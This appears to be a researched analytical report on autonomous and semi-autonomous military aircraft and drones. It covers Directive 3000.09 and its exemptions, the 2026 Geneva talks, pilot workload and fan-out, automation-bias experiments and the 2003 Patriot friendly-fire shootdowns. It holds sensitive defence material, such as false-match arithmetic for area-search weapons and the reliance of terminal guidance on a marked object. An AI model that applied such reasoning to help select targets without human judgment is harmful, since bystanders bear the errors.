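|---|---|---|---|
| Kızılelma, November 2025 | Jet-powered target drone | Tracked the target with the aircraft's own radar | Not clear from public accounts |
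| MQ-28, December 2025 | Jet-powered target drone | Moved to a firing position, using data from a crewed F/A-18F | An operator on a crewed E-7A radar aircraft |
| YFQ-44A, July 2026 | Digital target | Received the target data and carried out the shot | A human operator |

Before such a shot, engineers have to show that the missile will leave the aircraft cleanly. The air flowing around a wing can tip a released weapon back into the aircraft, so Anduril flew with inert weapons first. Col. Alec Spencer, who directs the Air Force office that clears combinations of aircraft and weapons, told the same conference that he wants more modelling and fewer flight tests. When the need is urgent, he will accept an "80% solution" where his engineers used to seek 99.9%. He seems to be describing how complete the evidence is rather than the chance of a clean release. As the approving authority, he then accepts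 the remaining risk.

The July shot supports much less than Aviation Today's reading of it as a sign that these aircraft are moving into missions that demand split-second decisions. A clean separation is evidence about airflow and release mechanisms, and a hit adds evidence about the data link, the missile's guidance and its fuse. The YFQ-44A's shot was at a digital target, so it could not provide the evidence that a hit would.

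None of the three shots tested the choice of a target, because the organisers had chosen the target before take-off and kept away other aircraft that the software might have confused with it. One success is also compatible with a failure rate of up to 95% by the usual calculation, and even a hundred hits would show only how reliable the missile and its data chain are. To test selection, the organisers would need to add friendly fighters, an airliner, decoys and an aircraft with a broken transponder, then count how often the software correctly recommended not firing.

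### Between a chosen target and a search area

Many missiles guide themselves at the end of their flight. An AIM-120, the type that the MQ-28 and YFQ-44A fired, flies most of the way using outside updates on the target's position. It then turns on its own radar and steers towards what it detects. A person chose the target, but the missile could still hit another aircraft that strayed close to that target.

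Israel's Harpy is a drone with a built-in warhead. Its crew sends it to an area, where it circles, searches for radar signals and dives at a radar whose signal matches one on its stored list. The crew chooses the area and the kind of signal, but not the individual radar.

The size of the area then becomes a safety setting. Say a weapon that recognises vehicles by their shape searches an area with 300 harmless vehicles in it, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching the target profile. The chance that at least one of them matches is

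1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ = 26%.

Doubling the length and width of the area brings in about 1,200 harmless vehicles and raises the chance of a false match to 70%, even with the same recognition software. A longer search has a similar effect because more vehicles drive through the area. If a person had to choose each target, a false match would produce a wrong suggestion, which that person could reject.

Small Ukrainian attack drones with terminal guidance fall between these cases. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, drones account for an estimated 70% of Russian casualties. On most small attack drones, a pilot steers by live video until impact. The radio link often fails in the last few hundred metres, because the drone drops behind trees or buildings and jammers are usually near valuable targets. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks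 an object on the screen, and the software searches each new frame for the same pattern and steers to keep it centred. The drone can then hit the object without a link, though simple versions of the software cannot identify what the object is.

The most quoted hit rates come from Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington. In 2025 she reported that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At the middle of those ranges, a unit would need 1.3 drones per hit instead of 6.7. But Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, estimated in the same year that 60–80% of Ukraine's drones of this type failed to reach their targets. That implies 20–40% reached them, so autonomous guidance would multiply the hit rate by about 2.5, not 5.

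Neither estimate comes from a controlled trial in which drones with and without the guidance attacked similar targets. Much of the available information comes from manufacturers and the units that use the drones. Pilots probably also tend to use the guidance when the object stands out clearly, which would make it look more effective than it is. Terminal guidance very likely helps a lot against jamming, but the size of the gain is uncertain. None of these figures measures whether pilots marked the right object, so a drone that hits a wrongly marked ambulance counts as a success.

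A weapon that relies on a pilot to mark its target needs little technical change to select its own, because engineers can replace the pilot's mark with a box drawn by a detector. According to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, activists report that drones have already attacked on their own in a few cases, though this is not widespread. RBC-Ukraine reports that Ukrainian manufacturers expect people to keep making the decision to strike even when reconnaissance drones fly without an operator.

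### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", as quoted by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. A system counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and could stop it.

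A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or specific groups, that an operator has selected. Software may find, track and identify possible targets, set when to fire and guide the weapon to the target. Under these definitions, a Ukrainian drone with terminal guidance would be semi-autonomous and a Harpy would be autonomous. A missile like the AIM-120 is semi-autonomous as long as crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen target is in view when the missile's radar switches on.

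The directive's central rule is that both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate". American diplomats have explained that the right level depends on the weapon and the setting, and that human judgment does not mean manual control. A commander could therefore exercise that judgment when activating a weapon, before anyone knows which vehicle it will hit. At the conference, Borger cited the directive as requiring humans to stay in control of lethal decisions. Testers now operate the CCA that way, but the directive is less strict and sets out how officials can approve a weapon that selects its own targets.

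A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get input from the operator. The controls must make clear what the operator has to do, what the system will do, and how to switch functions on and off. Designers must also apply MIL-STD-882E, including its lighter requirements for software that only advises an operator.

The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, mines, cyber capabilities or munitions that an operator guides by hand. The exemption for unarmed platforms is sensible for a tanker like the MQ-25A, but it also covers an unarmed surveillance drone, even if the drone's software finds, fixes and tracks the vehicle that another aircraft attacks. Systems that are not weapon systems are exempt too, which may well cover software like Maven that only recommends targets.

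Autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the head of research at the first review and the head of acquisition at the second. In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review but not the legal review.

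Four groups of weapons don't need senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- supervised systems that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks by objects such as rockets;
- supervised systems that defend deployed unmanned vehicles against such objects;
- weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, to objects.

A CCA whose operator selects every target belongs in the first group. The exemption for defending unmanned vehicles would probably cover a CCA that the Air Force allowed to shoot down incoming missiles by itself while an operator watched. Whether the exemption would also cover firing at a crewed enemy fighter depends on how lawyers interpret the words "materiel targets".

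Programmes have to record their reasons for claiming an exemption but needn't publish them. No weapon was known to have gone through senior review as of 2019, according to a report for Congress quoted by Human Rights Watch (2023), and in January 2023 a Pentagon official declined to say whether any had. Outsiders can't tell whether nobody had proposed a weapon that needed senior review or the reviews were secret.

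**Testing.** The directive calls for realistic tests against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures, and for further tests when the software changes after its first operational evaluation. An approved autonomous weapon must go through senior review again if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially. Jensen's overnight corrections would be hard to reconcile with these requirements if the CCA ever became an autonomous weapon. The directive sets no maximum error rate, but it makes the head of research responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

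### A doctrine, an order and a Senate bill

The directive may soon change. According to Bloomberg, the targeting doctrine of April 2026 has a new chapter on the future. It says that a human in the loop currently initiates actions, and describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the person on the loop instead. It also says the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems.

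The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both statements can be true, since one concerns the present and the other the future. Under the doctrine, commanders are also responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tools they use. The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't include any.

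President Trump signed an order on 5 June to speed up military use of AI, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary) 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and required yearly reviews after that. No revised directive seems to have been published by late November, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the rules. The memorandum also provided for a classified annex, so some of the new policy may never be public.

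The memorandum gives some hints about the revision. It calls for AI that is reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A human on the loop would satisfy that definition, which does not mention approval before each attack. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions should be updated because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

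The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put part of the policy into law. Its draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June, keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds requirements, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Systems would have to let operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control. They would also have to record how they selected targets and give operators enough data to monitor them. The Pentagon would maintain a repository of failures and near misses, and nobody could use AI or autonomy for a decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

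The records and the repository may be the most useful parts, because they could help investigators determine whether the software or the person caused a bad strike. The bill urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies rather than slow their adoption. It also relies on the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the administration proposed to cut by two thirds. These provisions will take effect only if Congress keeps them in the final act.

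The Pentagon is reorganising to buy more of these systems. In September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, and the committee's bill would authorise something similar. Hegseth ordered a path to establishing the command by October 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Army also wants to speed up "autonomous fires", among other systems, by the 2028 financial year.

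### The attacker's duties, and the legal review of weapons

An attacker has three duties under the law of war, whatever national policy allows. Distinction requires attacking only military objects, fighters, and civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Precaution requires doing what is feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

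A person who selects one vehicle makes these judgements about an actual object at a known time, but a person who activates a weapon to search an area for two hours has to make them in advance, for every attack that might follow. A check that the area is empty soon loses its value, because a bus travelling at 40 km/h can arrive from 20 kilometres away in half an hour. The military advantage of an attack also changes. Destroying a radar may matter greatly while bombers are on their way but hardly at all after they have turned back.

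The duty to call off an attack is especially hard to meet. If the communications link still works, someone may be able to stop the weapon. Without a working link, the weapon itself must detect that the situation has changed, or its user must limit the search to a time and place where a change is unlikely.

Many states must also determine, before using a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit it in some or all circumstances. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires this of its parties. The United States has not joined the treaty but reviews weapons under its own policy. Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's General Counsel takes part in assessing the legality of weapons that go to senior review.

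Legal reviewers ask whether a weapon causes unnecessary suffering, whether its users can direct it at a specific military target and limit its effects, and whether a treaty bans it. For an ordinary bomb, they can answer mostly from the design and test results. For a weapon that selects its own targets, the answers also depend on how well it recognises objects in a particular place, so reviewers need error rates for each set of conditions. Old results can quickly stop applying, as when the Air Force program was right only a quarter of the time with a new sensor. A retrained network may therefore need a new review, even if the airframe and warhead are unchanged. States rarely publish their reviews, so it is hard to know how carefully they conduct them.

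### Whether states need new law

The United States largely favours leaving controls on autonomous weapons to individual states under existing law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a report in *The Guardian*. The argument for this approach is that distinction, proportionality and precaution bind attackers whatever weapon they use, and that commanders remain responsible. Governments can also revise their own policies faster than 128 states can agree on a treaty.

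In 2023 the UN and ICRC said in a joint appeal that, without a specific agreement, states can hold different views on how the general rules apply to autonomous weapons. For example, another government could copy the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" from the American directive and still approve a weapon that the Pentagon would reject. A new treaty could help a careful government that wants to know what it may build, or a court trying to judge a commander who relied on software. Defenders of existing law can reply that a government willing to ignore proportionality would ignore a new treaty too, which is probably right about the worst offenders.

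Regulation would allow some autonomous weapons within binding limits on their targets, the area and duration of their search, and the number of attacks, with a person able to intervene. The calculation for 300 vehicles suggests why such limits could work, because the risk falls as the area shrinks, even if the software doesn't improve. The limits are hard to write because a ship defending itself against missiles and a drone over a town need very different ones, so negotiators use flexible wording. ThePrint quotes the phrase "context appropriate human judgment and control" from the draft under discussion in March, and states could disagree about that almost as easily as they disagree now. Compliance is also hard to check, since an inspector looking at a drone can't see whether its software waits for approval, and an update could quickly remove that step. Records of target selection would help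 after an incident, if the state released them.

The arguments for banning autonomous weapons are both moral and practical. UN Secretary-General António Guterres calls these weapons "morally repugnant", and many campaigners believe a machine should not decide to kill a person, however accurate it is. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) makes the practical case, citing the uncertainty described earlier about who or what will trigger a strike. Opponents reply that software might one day make fewer mistakes than frightened or exhausted soldiers, in which case a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. A broad ban would also cover defensive systems like C-RAM.

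Better accuracy would weaken the practical argument but not the moral one. The C-RAM objection is weaker than it seems because few serious proposals would ban all autonomous weapons. The ICRC wants to prohibit weapons that are too unpredictable or that target people, and to regulate the rest. Much of the disagreement between supporters of a ban and supporters of regulation is therefore about which weapons to prohibit. Existing law seems most adequate when a person selects each target and can apply the law to something they have seen, and least adequate for weapons that search an area where civilians live.

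### The Geneva talks of November 2026

States have discussed these weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. After three years of work on the elements of an agreement, a group of government experts adopted a report on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript. RBC-Ukraine reports that the American and Russian delegations spent about 15 hours editing the draft and removed a requirement for a person to check AI-identified targets before a strike.

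The treaty's review conference opened on 16 November. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiating binding rules. A separate Irish-led group of 50 states wanted experts to negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and produce a draft protocol that year. About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relies on Reuters. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

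The talks ran into the early hours of Saturday 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed. "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" replaced "protocol". At about two in the morning, a version still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. States agreed to elaborate an instrument by consensus by 2028, but did not settle whether it will be binding.

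Løvold, who works for an organisation that campaigns for a treaty, blames both powers. But according to RBC-Ukraine, diplomats quoted by *The Guardian* accused the Russian delegation of deliberately dragging out the talks and said the Americans were looking for a statement that everyone could accept. Reports also conflict over France and Germany. Bot Mutiny lists both among the 50 states that asked for a strict mandate to negotiate, but RBC-Ukraine puts them among those that preferred a non-binding agreement.

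Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could view it pessimistically, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). She urged states to start work on the strongest possible instrument. Løvold thinks states that want binding rules will now have to pursue them elsewhere. Governments have already gone outside the convention, where no single state could block agreement, to negotiate the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China joined neither, and a treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way might not bind them either.

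## How people supervise several tasks at once

Whether a person must approve each strike matters little if that person is flying a fighter, checking a drone's fuel and looking at a blurred image of a lorry in the same half-minute. To control a task, people need information about what is happening and enough time to consider it. They also need to understand what the software can and can't do, and to have both the authority to overrule it and a working control for doing so.

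Any one of these can be missing when the others are present. A pilot whose data link has just failed may fully understand the situation but be unable to change it. An analyst on the ground may have a good link and plenty of time but see only the image that the software selected. An officer who expects a reprimand for every attack they stop has the technical means to stop one but little authority to do so. Improving one element can also weaken another, since extra information takes time to read.

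### When nobody answers

Approval (a person in the loop) and veto (a person on the loop) differ most when the person doesn't respond, because the system holds off under approval but goes ahead under veto. Direct command also has a default for when the operator gives no command.

| Arrangement | What the person does | What happens if the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Direct command | Orders each action | The aircraft carries on with its last order |
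| Approval before action | Accepts or rejects each proposal | The software doesn't act |
| Veto during action | Stops the proposals they object to | The software acts |

Approval and veto lead to the same results when the person has time to review every proposal. Suppose software makes 100 proposals, 5 of them wrong, and a busy pilot reviews only 80 in time but catches every wrong one among them. Under approval, the unreviewed proposals lapse, so no wrong proposal goes ahead, but about 19 of the 95 right ones are lost. Under veto, the unreviewed proposals go ahead, so all 95 right ones are carried out, along with about one wrong one. If the pilot reviews only half of the proposals, approval loses about 48 right ones and veto lets through two or three wrong ones.

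If the proposals are turns to avoid other aircraft, 19 lapses could mean a collision, while an unnecessary turn costs a little fuel. The software should then act unless someone stops it, as it does with a breakaway from a tanker. If the proposals are strikes, the single wrong one may kill a busload of people, and the software can usually propose the lapsed ones again. A pilot could therefore sensibly use veto for an aircraft's route and approval for its weapons. (Directive 3000.09 leaves room for either arrangement with weapons, though veto may require senior review.)

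Approval may also help people perform better. In 2002 Ruff, Narayanan and Draper had people supervise up to four simulated aircraft in a target-finding task under manual control, approval and veto, and varied the accuracy of the software's advice. People performed best with approval. A likely reason is that having to answer requests keeps them aware of what the aircraft are doing, whereas someone who only steps in for exceptions can lose track. With eight aircraft, the requests might pile up and cancel the benefit, but the study tested no more than four.

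### One pilot and one drone, so far

In October 2026 an F-22 pilot directly commanded a YFQ-44A drone in flight. According to ExecutiveGov, the pilot gave broad tactical instructions, which the drone's software turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The demonstration involved only one drone, and the Air Force's announcement, as ExecutiveGov reports it, included no measure of the pilot's workload.

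Trevithick reports proposals for three to eight drones per crewed fighter, but says it is unclear how many the Air Force now expects one person to manage. F-22 pilots are to be the first to control the drones from the air, followed by pilots of the F-35 and the future F-47.

Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in the Air Force's acquisition office, told a conference on 1 December 2026 that "we risk drowning people in the data" once all these systems are connected. He said the mental load was already overwhelming operators. He proposed an interface like a phone's, very complex inside but simple to use, so that even deciding what to shoot becomes largely intuitive.

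*Air Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says* (Losey, 2022) describes a paper by Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, who urged the Air Force to make sure that directing drones would not overwhelm pilots. Ernst et al. expect managing the escorting drones to become one of a fighter pilot's main functions and ordinary piloting to matter less.

A simple interface would help with routes, but for targets somebody has to decide what information to leave out. A red symbol and an approve button let the pilot answer quickly, but they omit the details that make a cue worth checking. With so little to work out, the decision feels intuitive even when the target is doubtful and the pilot should think it through.

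### How many aircraft can one person handle?

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, give a formula for the number of robots that one person can keep working, which they call fan-out:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to deal with it. If each aircraft can be left for 300 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, one person can serve 15 others before returning to the first. The total of 16 aircraft is called the fan-out. An aircraft that someone steers by hand has a neglect time close to zero and a fan-out of about one, so nobody can supervise a group until flight software does the steering.

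Pressing buttons is a small part of the interaction. Olsen and Goodrich divide it into choosing which robot to help, regaining the context, planning what the robot should do, and expressing the plan in a form the robot accepts. They think regaining context probably limits fan-out the most, however capable the robots become. A pilott who turns to another drone has to remember or find out where it is, what it was doing and what it can do. This takes longer when the drones differ in type. It would also make handovers harder, and the American services want their operators to be able to pass control of drones to one another.

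The formula is optimistic because it treats the person as always free at the moment an aircraft needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added the time that aircraft spend waiting:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

An aircraft waits while the person supervising it works out its problem, deals with another aircraft, or has yet to respond to a new situation (Corbin, Kunzi and Yue, 2009, *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's*). In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, including these delays cut the predicted number of aircraft one person could control by up to 67%, so a prediction of 12 could fall to 4. Most of the delay occurred because the person lost awareness of the situation.

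They also tested a highly automated veto system, and the predicted number still fell by 36%. Such a system should remove most of the queuing because the software doesn't wait for the person to answer routine requests, but the person still has to notice any request that isn't routine.

### The same pilot, watching routes and judging targets

The invented figures below illustrate how much the answer depends on the task. The left column is for a pilot checking that drones are following their routes, and the right column is for the same pilot judging the possible targets that the drones find.

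| | Watching a route | Judging a target |
|---|---|---|
| Time the aircraft can be left alone | 300 s | 60 s |
| Time each interaction takes | 20 s | 40 s |
| Fan-out without waiting | 16 | 2.5 |
| Average waiting time | 20 s | 20 s |
| Fan-out with waiting | 8.5 | 2 |

With these numbers, a pilot could just about manage routes for eight drones, the highest proposed ratio, but could not manage targets for even three, the lowest. The number of drones a pilot can control therefore depends on the task, much as an aircraft's level of autonomy does.

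On a real sortie, the drones do a mix of tasks. Olsen and Goodrich measure a robot's demand for attention as interaction time divided by the sum of interaction time and neglect time. In the example, a drone on a route takes about 6% of the pilot's time and a drone finding targets takes 40%. Four drones on routes and one finding targets would take 65%. If one of the four also starts finding targets, the total rises to 99%, which leaves the pilot almost no time to fly the fighter.

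Averages also don't show the delays that occur when several requests arrive at once. If three drones each report a possible target at the same moment, the third report waits 80 seconds, and by then a moving target may be more than a kilometre away.

A person or software has to put the requests in order. Olsen and Goodrich compare three ways of doing this. Showing each robot in turn can leave an urgent case waiting, letting the person choose takes more of their effort, and having software rank the robots by need can fail when a faulty robot keeps sending requests for help. On a CCA, a bad sensor could produce a stream of false target alerts and push a real collision warning down the list, so safety warnings need a separate channel.

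An air force could also raise fan-out by having pilots spend less time on each target, but nobody should want that. If a pilot spends 10 seconds on each target instead of 40, the formula that leaves out waiting time gives seven drones instead of two or three. The formula measures how many aircraft stay busy, so a pilot who approves every suggestion gets a high fan-out. Any report of a ratio that includes weapons should also give the time allowed for each judgement and the share of wrong suggestions that people catch in that time.

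### Experiments on wrong advice

MIL-STD-882E sets lighter requirements for software that only advises, but these depend on a person catching the software's errors. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, makes people less likely to catch them.

*The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, by Cummings and Guerlain, describes an experiment based on a new version of the US Navy's Tomahawk missile, which commanders can redirect in flight. When an urgent target appears, an operator has to choose which missile to divert to it, perhaps from more than 100 in the air. In the experiment, 64 engineering students with about an hour and a half of training made this choice twice from a printed table, once with the computer's ranked recommendations and once without. For half of the students, the top recommendation was wrong because of intelligence that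 the algorithm couldn't take into account.

Students decided significantly faster with recommendations, but they were not significantly more accurate overall. Those given a wrong recommendation made more errors than those given a right one (p = 0.024). Both groups took about as long to decide, which suggests that many students given a wrong recommendation never noticed a conflict. The test was small, with one aided decision per person. The p-value also deserves some caution because it comes from a statistical test for paired answers, and the two groups seem to have been different people. In response, Cummings and Guerlain changed the design so that the next version of the software would still find the missiles able to reach the target but wouldn't recommend one.

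Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran a much larger experiment on how far advice influences people in general, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. Over ten rounds, 9,000 adults in nine countries had 7 or 10 seconds per picture to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or enemy. In most rounds, an AI program or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

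People with a moderate knowledge of AI were the most influenced by its advice. They changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. The figures include changes towards both right and wrong answers, so they measure how much the advice influenced people, not how much harm it did.

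In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. In 3.9% of trials in the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer that the AI had suggested, compared with 9.0% for the other group. Only about half of that advice was wrong. When it was wrong, the rates estimated with a statistical model were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

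The 8% error rate leaves out people who had made the same mistake before the AI made its suggestion. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77% of the time. If they did equally well in the easy rounds, 23% would already have agreed with a wrong suggestion and another 8% would have adopted it, so cadets would have missed the AI's error about three times in ten. The public, who were right only 52% of the time in practice, would have missed it about two times in three. These figures are rough, but they show that a person without automation bias can still be a poor check on the AI if they can't recognise the aircraft unaided.

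Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure probably overstates how often people distrust good advice. The number of trials matches the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so the figure seems to include people whose first answer already agreed with the AI and so had nothing to change.

No lives were at stake in either survey. A pilot watching six drones could easily miss an alert, but people in the surveys couldn't, because every opinion appeared on the screen in front of them.

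### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war, killing three people. The first, on 23 March, was the British Tornado mentioned earlier, and the second, on 2 April, was a US Navy F/A-18. Horowitz and Kahn attribute both to a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and was made worse by an established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings.

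The crew that fired on the Tornado had formal control. They saw the track, could have held fire and chose to launch. But the British inquiry found that they had about one minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The display showed an incoming missile, and they had no good independent way to check. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

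In the second case, officers reportedly ordered the launchers made ready in response to what looked like a ballistic missile, meaning only to prepare. The battery was set to fire automatically, so it fired even though no one had decided whether to shoot.

That default made sense for real ballistic missiles, which can arrive before an officer has finished asking questions and may kill the crew of a battery that waits for approval. But it applied to whatever the software labelled a missile, so a recognition error put a friendly aircraft in the category where people had the least time to object. The same could happen with a CCA allowed to shoot down incoming missiles by itself, if it mistook a crewed aircraft for one.

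Too much distrust of machines can also be dangerous. Kahn and colleagues cite the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes, who in 1988 rejected their combat system's correct output and shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

**Workload limits.** The waiting-time simulations support some cap on how much one person supervises, though no public test seems to have set one for CCAs. A cap on decisions per hour would work better than a cap on aircraft, since one drone over a busy road may produce more decisions than six on patrol. A pilot who spends 40 seconds on each target and can spare half of their time can judge 45 an hour. Beyond that, the drones could pass requests to people elsewhere. At that pace, the 5,000 targets a day that Maven can process would fill about seven eight-hour shifts, which is too much for a cockpit but can be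 staffed at a headquarters. Sending requests there would make the communications link the weak point and give an enemy more reason to jam it.

Some people respond to information about reliability. West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly "undergone extensive testing and training" as when it was described as still in testing, but the description made almost no difference to comparable members of the public. Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' response as a sign of good judgement. It was sensible, but the cadets were trusting a label they couldn't check, and the well-tested adviser was no more likely to be right because the researchers had set its answers at random. A confidence score on a target is also such a label, and a program that shows 90% confidence when it is right a quarter of the time would mislead a careful operator more than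 a careless one.

Showing operators the evidence may be safer than showing them a recommendation with a score. Cummings and Guerlain cite a study by Sarter and Schroeder of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Accurate advice improved the pilots' performance, but those given wrong advice did worse than those given none. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that unless an aid is perfectly reliable, displays should describe the situation rather than recommend an action. Decisions take longer without a recommendation, which lowers fan-out, the number of aircraft one person can supervise.

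**Training.** The gap between cadets and the public is encouraging, and it remained after Kahn and colleagues controlled for age, sex, practice scores, and trust in and knowledge of AI. But it doesn't show that training caused the difference, because the academy selects its cadets and they took the survey three years after the public did. In the nine-country results, people with moderate knowledge of AI were the easiest to sway. If that pattern is causal, a one-day introductory course could make operators more susceptible. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* recommends qualification standards for users, but also concludes from a comparison of Airbus and Boeing cockpits that interface design contributes to automation bias even in highly trained pilots.

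MIT Lincoln Laboratory is trying a more specific kind of training with ARCADE, a tool that lets pilots ask after a flight why a CCA did what it did and answers from the mission data. Jensen's unit has a prototype to test. Pilots who learn where a drone tends to go wrong should know better when to check it, but the laboratory has not reported any measured effect. ARCADE is itself an AI system, and its developers acknowledge that it can invent plausible answers. Pilots would be relying on those answers to judge how far to trust the drone.

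The Tornado inquiry is the best evidence for slower defaults, since a short wait would probably have saved two lives. Time alone may not be enough, because the students with a bad Tomahawk recommendation set their own pace and still didn't slow down. A delay helps if something useful happens during it, such as a second sensor looking at the object or a track changing course. It also has to end in the safer outcome, so if the pilot is still busy after 30 seconds, the strike request should expire instead of being carried out. Unlike a battery under missile attack, a CCA looking at a possible radar vehicle often has time to wait, and if it is lost as a result, no one is on board.

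## How the stakes compare, and where the division by task fails

A jet looking at a lorry can usually wait safely for a person's answer, but a jet closing on a tanker can't. The table compares six tasks on this and the other questions about stakes. Surveillance means collecting images and signals over an area, and jamming means transmitting noise or false signals to disrupt an enemy's radar, radio or satellite receiver. The entries describe typical cases, and any of them could differ on an unusual flight.

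| Task | Worst likely harm | Who bears it | Can anyone undo it? | Time to notice an error | Can instruments measure success? | Usual human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying and landing | Loss of the aircraft, or deaths if it hits someone | The owner, nearby crews, people below | Usually, by turning or climbing away | Seconds | Yes | Watches and can intervene |
| Refuelling | Loss of both aircraft and their crews | Crews of the tanker and receiver | Usually, by backing away | Seconds | Yes | Permits contact, can order a breakaway |
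| Surveillance | Little directly, but deaths if an error reaches a strike list | People at the place observed | Yes, until someone acts on it | Hours to years | Coverage yes, meaning no | Chooses where to look, interprets the results |
| Jamming | Lost signals, occasionally an accident | The enemy and anyone else using the signal | The jamming yes, an accident no | Seconds to hours | Partly | Sets frequencies, area and times |
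| Target recognition | A missed threat, or an attack on the wrong object | Friendly forces or bystanders | Yes, until weapon release | Seconds to hours | Object type yes, lawfulness no | Checks the cue |
| Weapon release | Death and destruction | People at or near the target | No | Seconds, if the weapon can turn away | The hit yes, the choice of target no | Approves each attack |

### Lethal tasks and severe errors

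Of the six tasks, only weapon release can be meant to kill, but errors in the others kill people too. The refuelling collision over Palomares killed seven people. MIL-STD-882E puts a fatal docking error and a fatal strike error in the same top severity category, so dividing tasks into lethal and non-lethal doesn't separate them by severity.

As with landing, the bigger differences are in whether anyone can undo an error and whether instruments can detect it. A missed docking is obvious within seconds, and the receiver can usually back away having lost only time and fuel. A strike on the wrong target can't be undone, and instruments may not detect the error, because the aircraft and weapon can work correctly even when the choice of target was wrong.

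American policy doesn't divide weapons by lethality either. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that Directive 3000.09 had made it easier to develop an armed robot dog by exempting from senior review supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles. An autonomous weapon that used non-lethal force on people would still need the review, since the non-lethal exemption covers only weapons used against equipment.

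The distinction between lethal and non-lethal tasks matters for a reason other than how dangerous each task is. Someone who thinks a machine should never decide to kill a person can accept that refuelling is dangerous and still want a human to choose every target. But that view doesn't help determine how much testing the refuelling software needs.

### Surveillance that feeds a strike list

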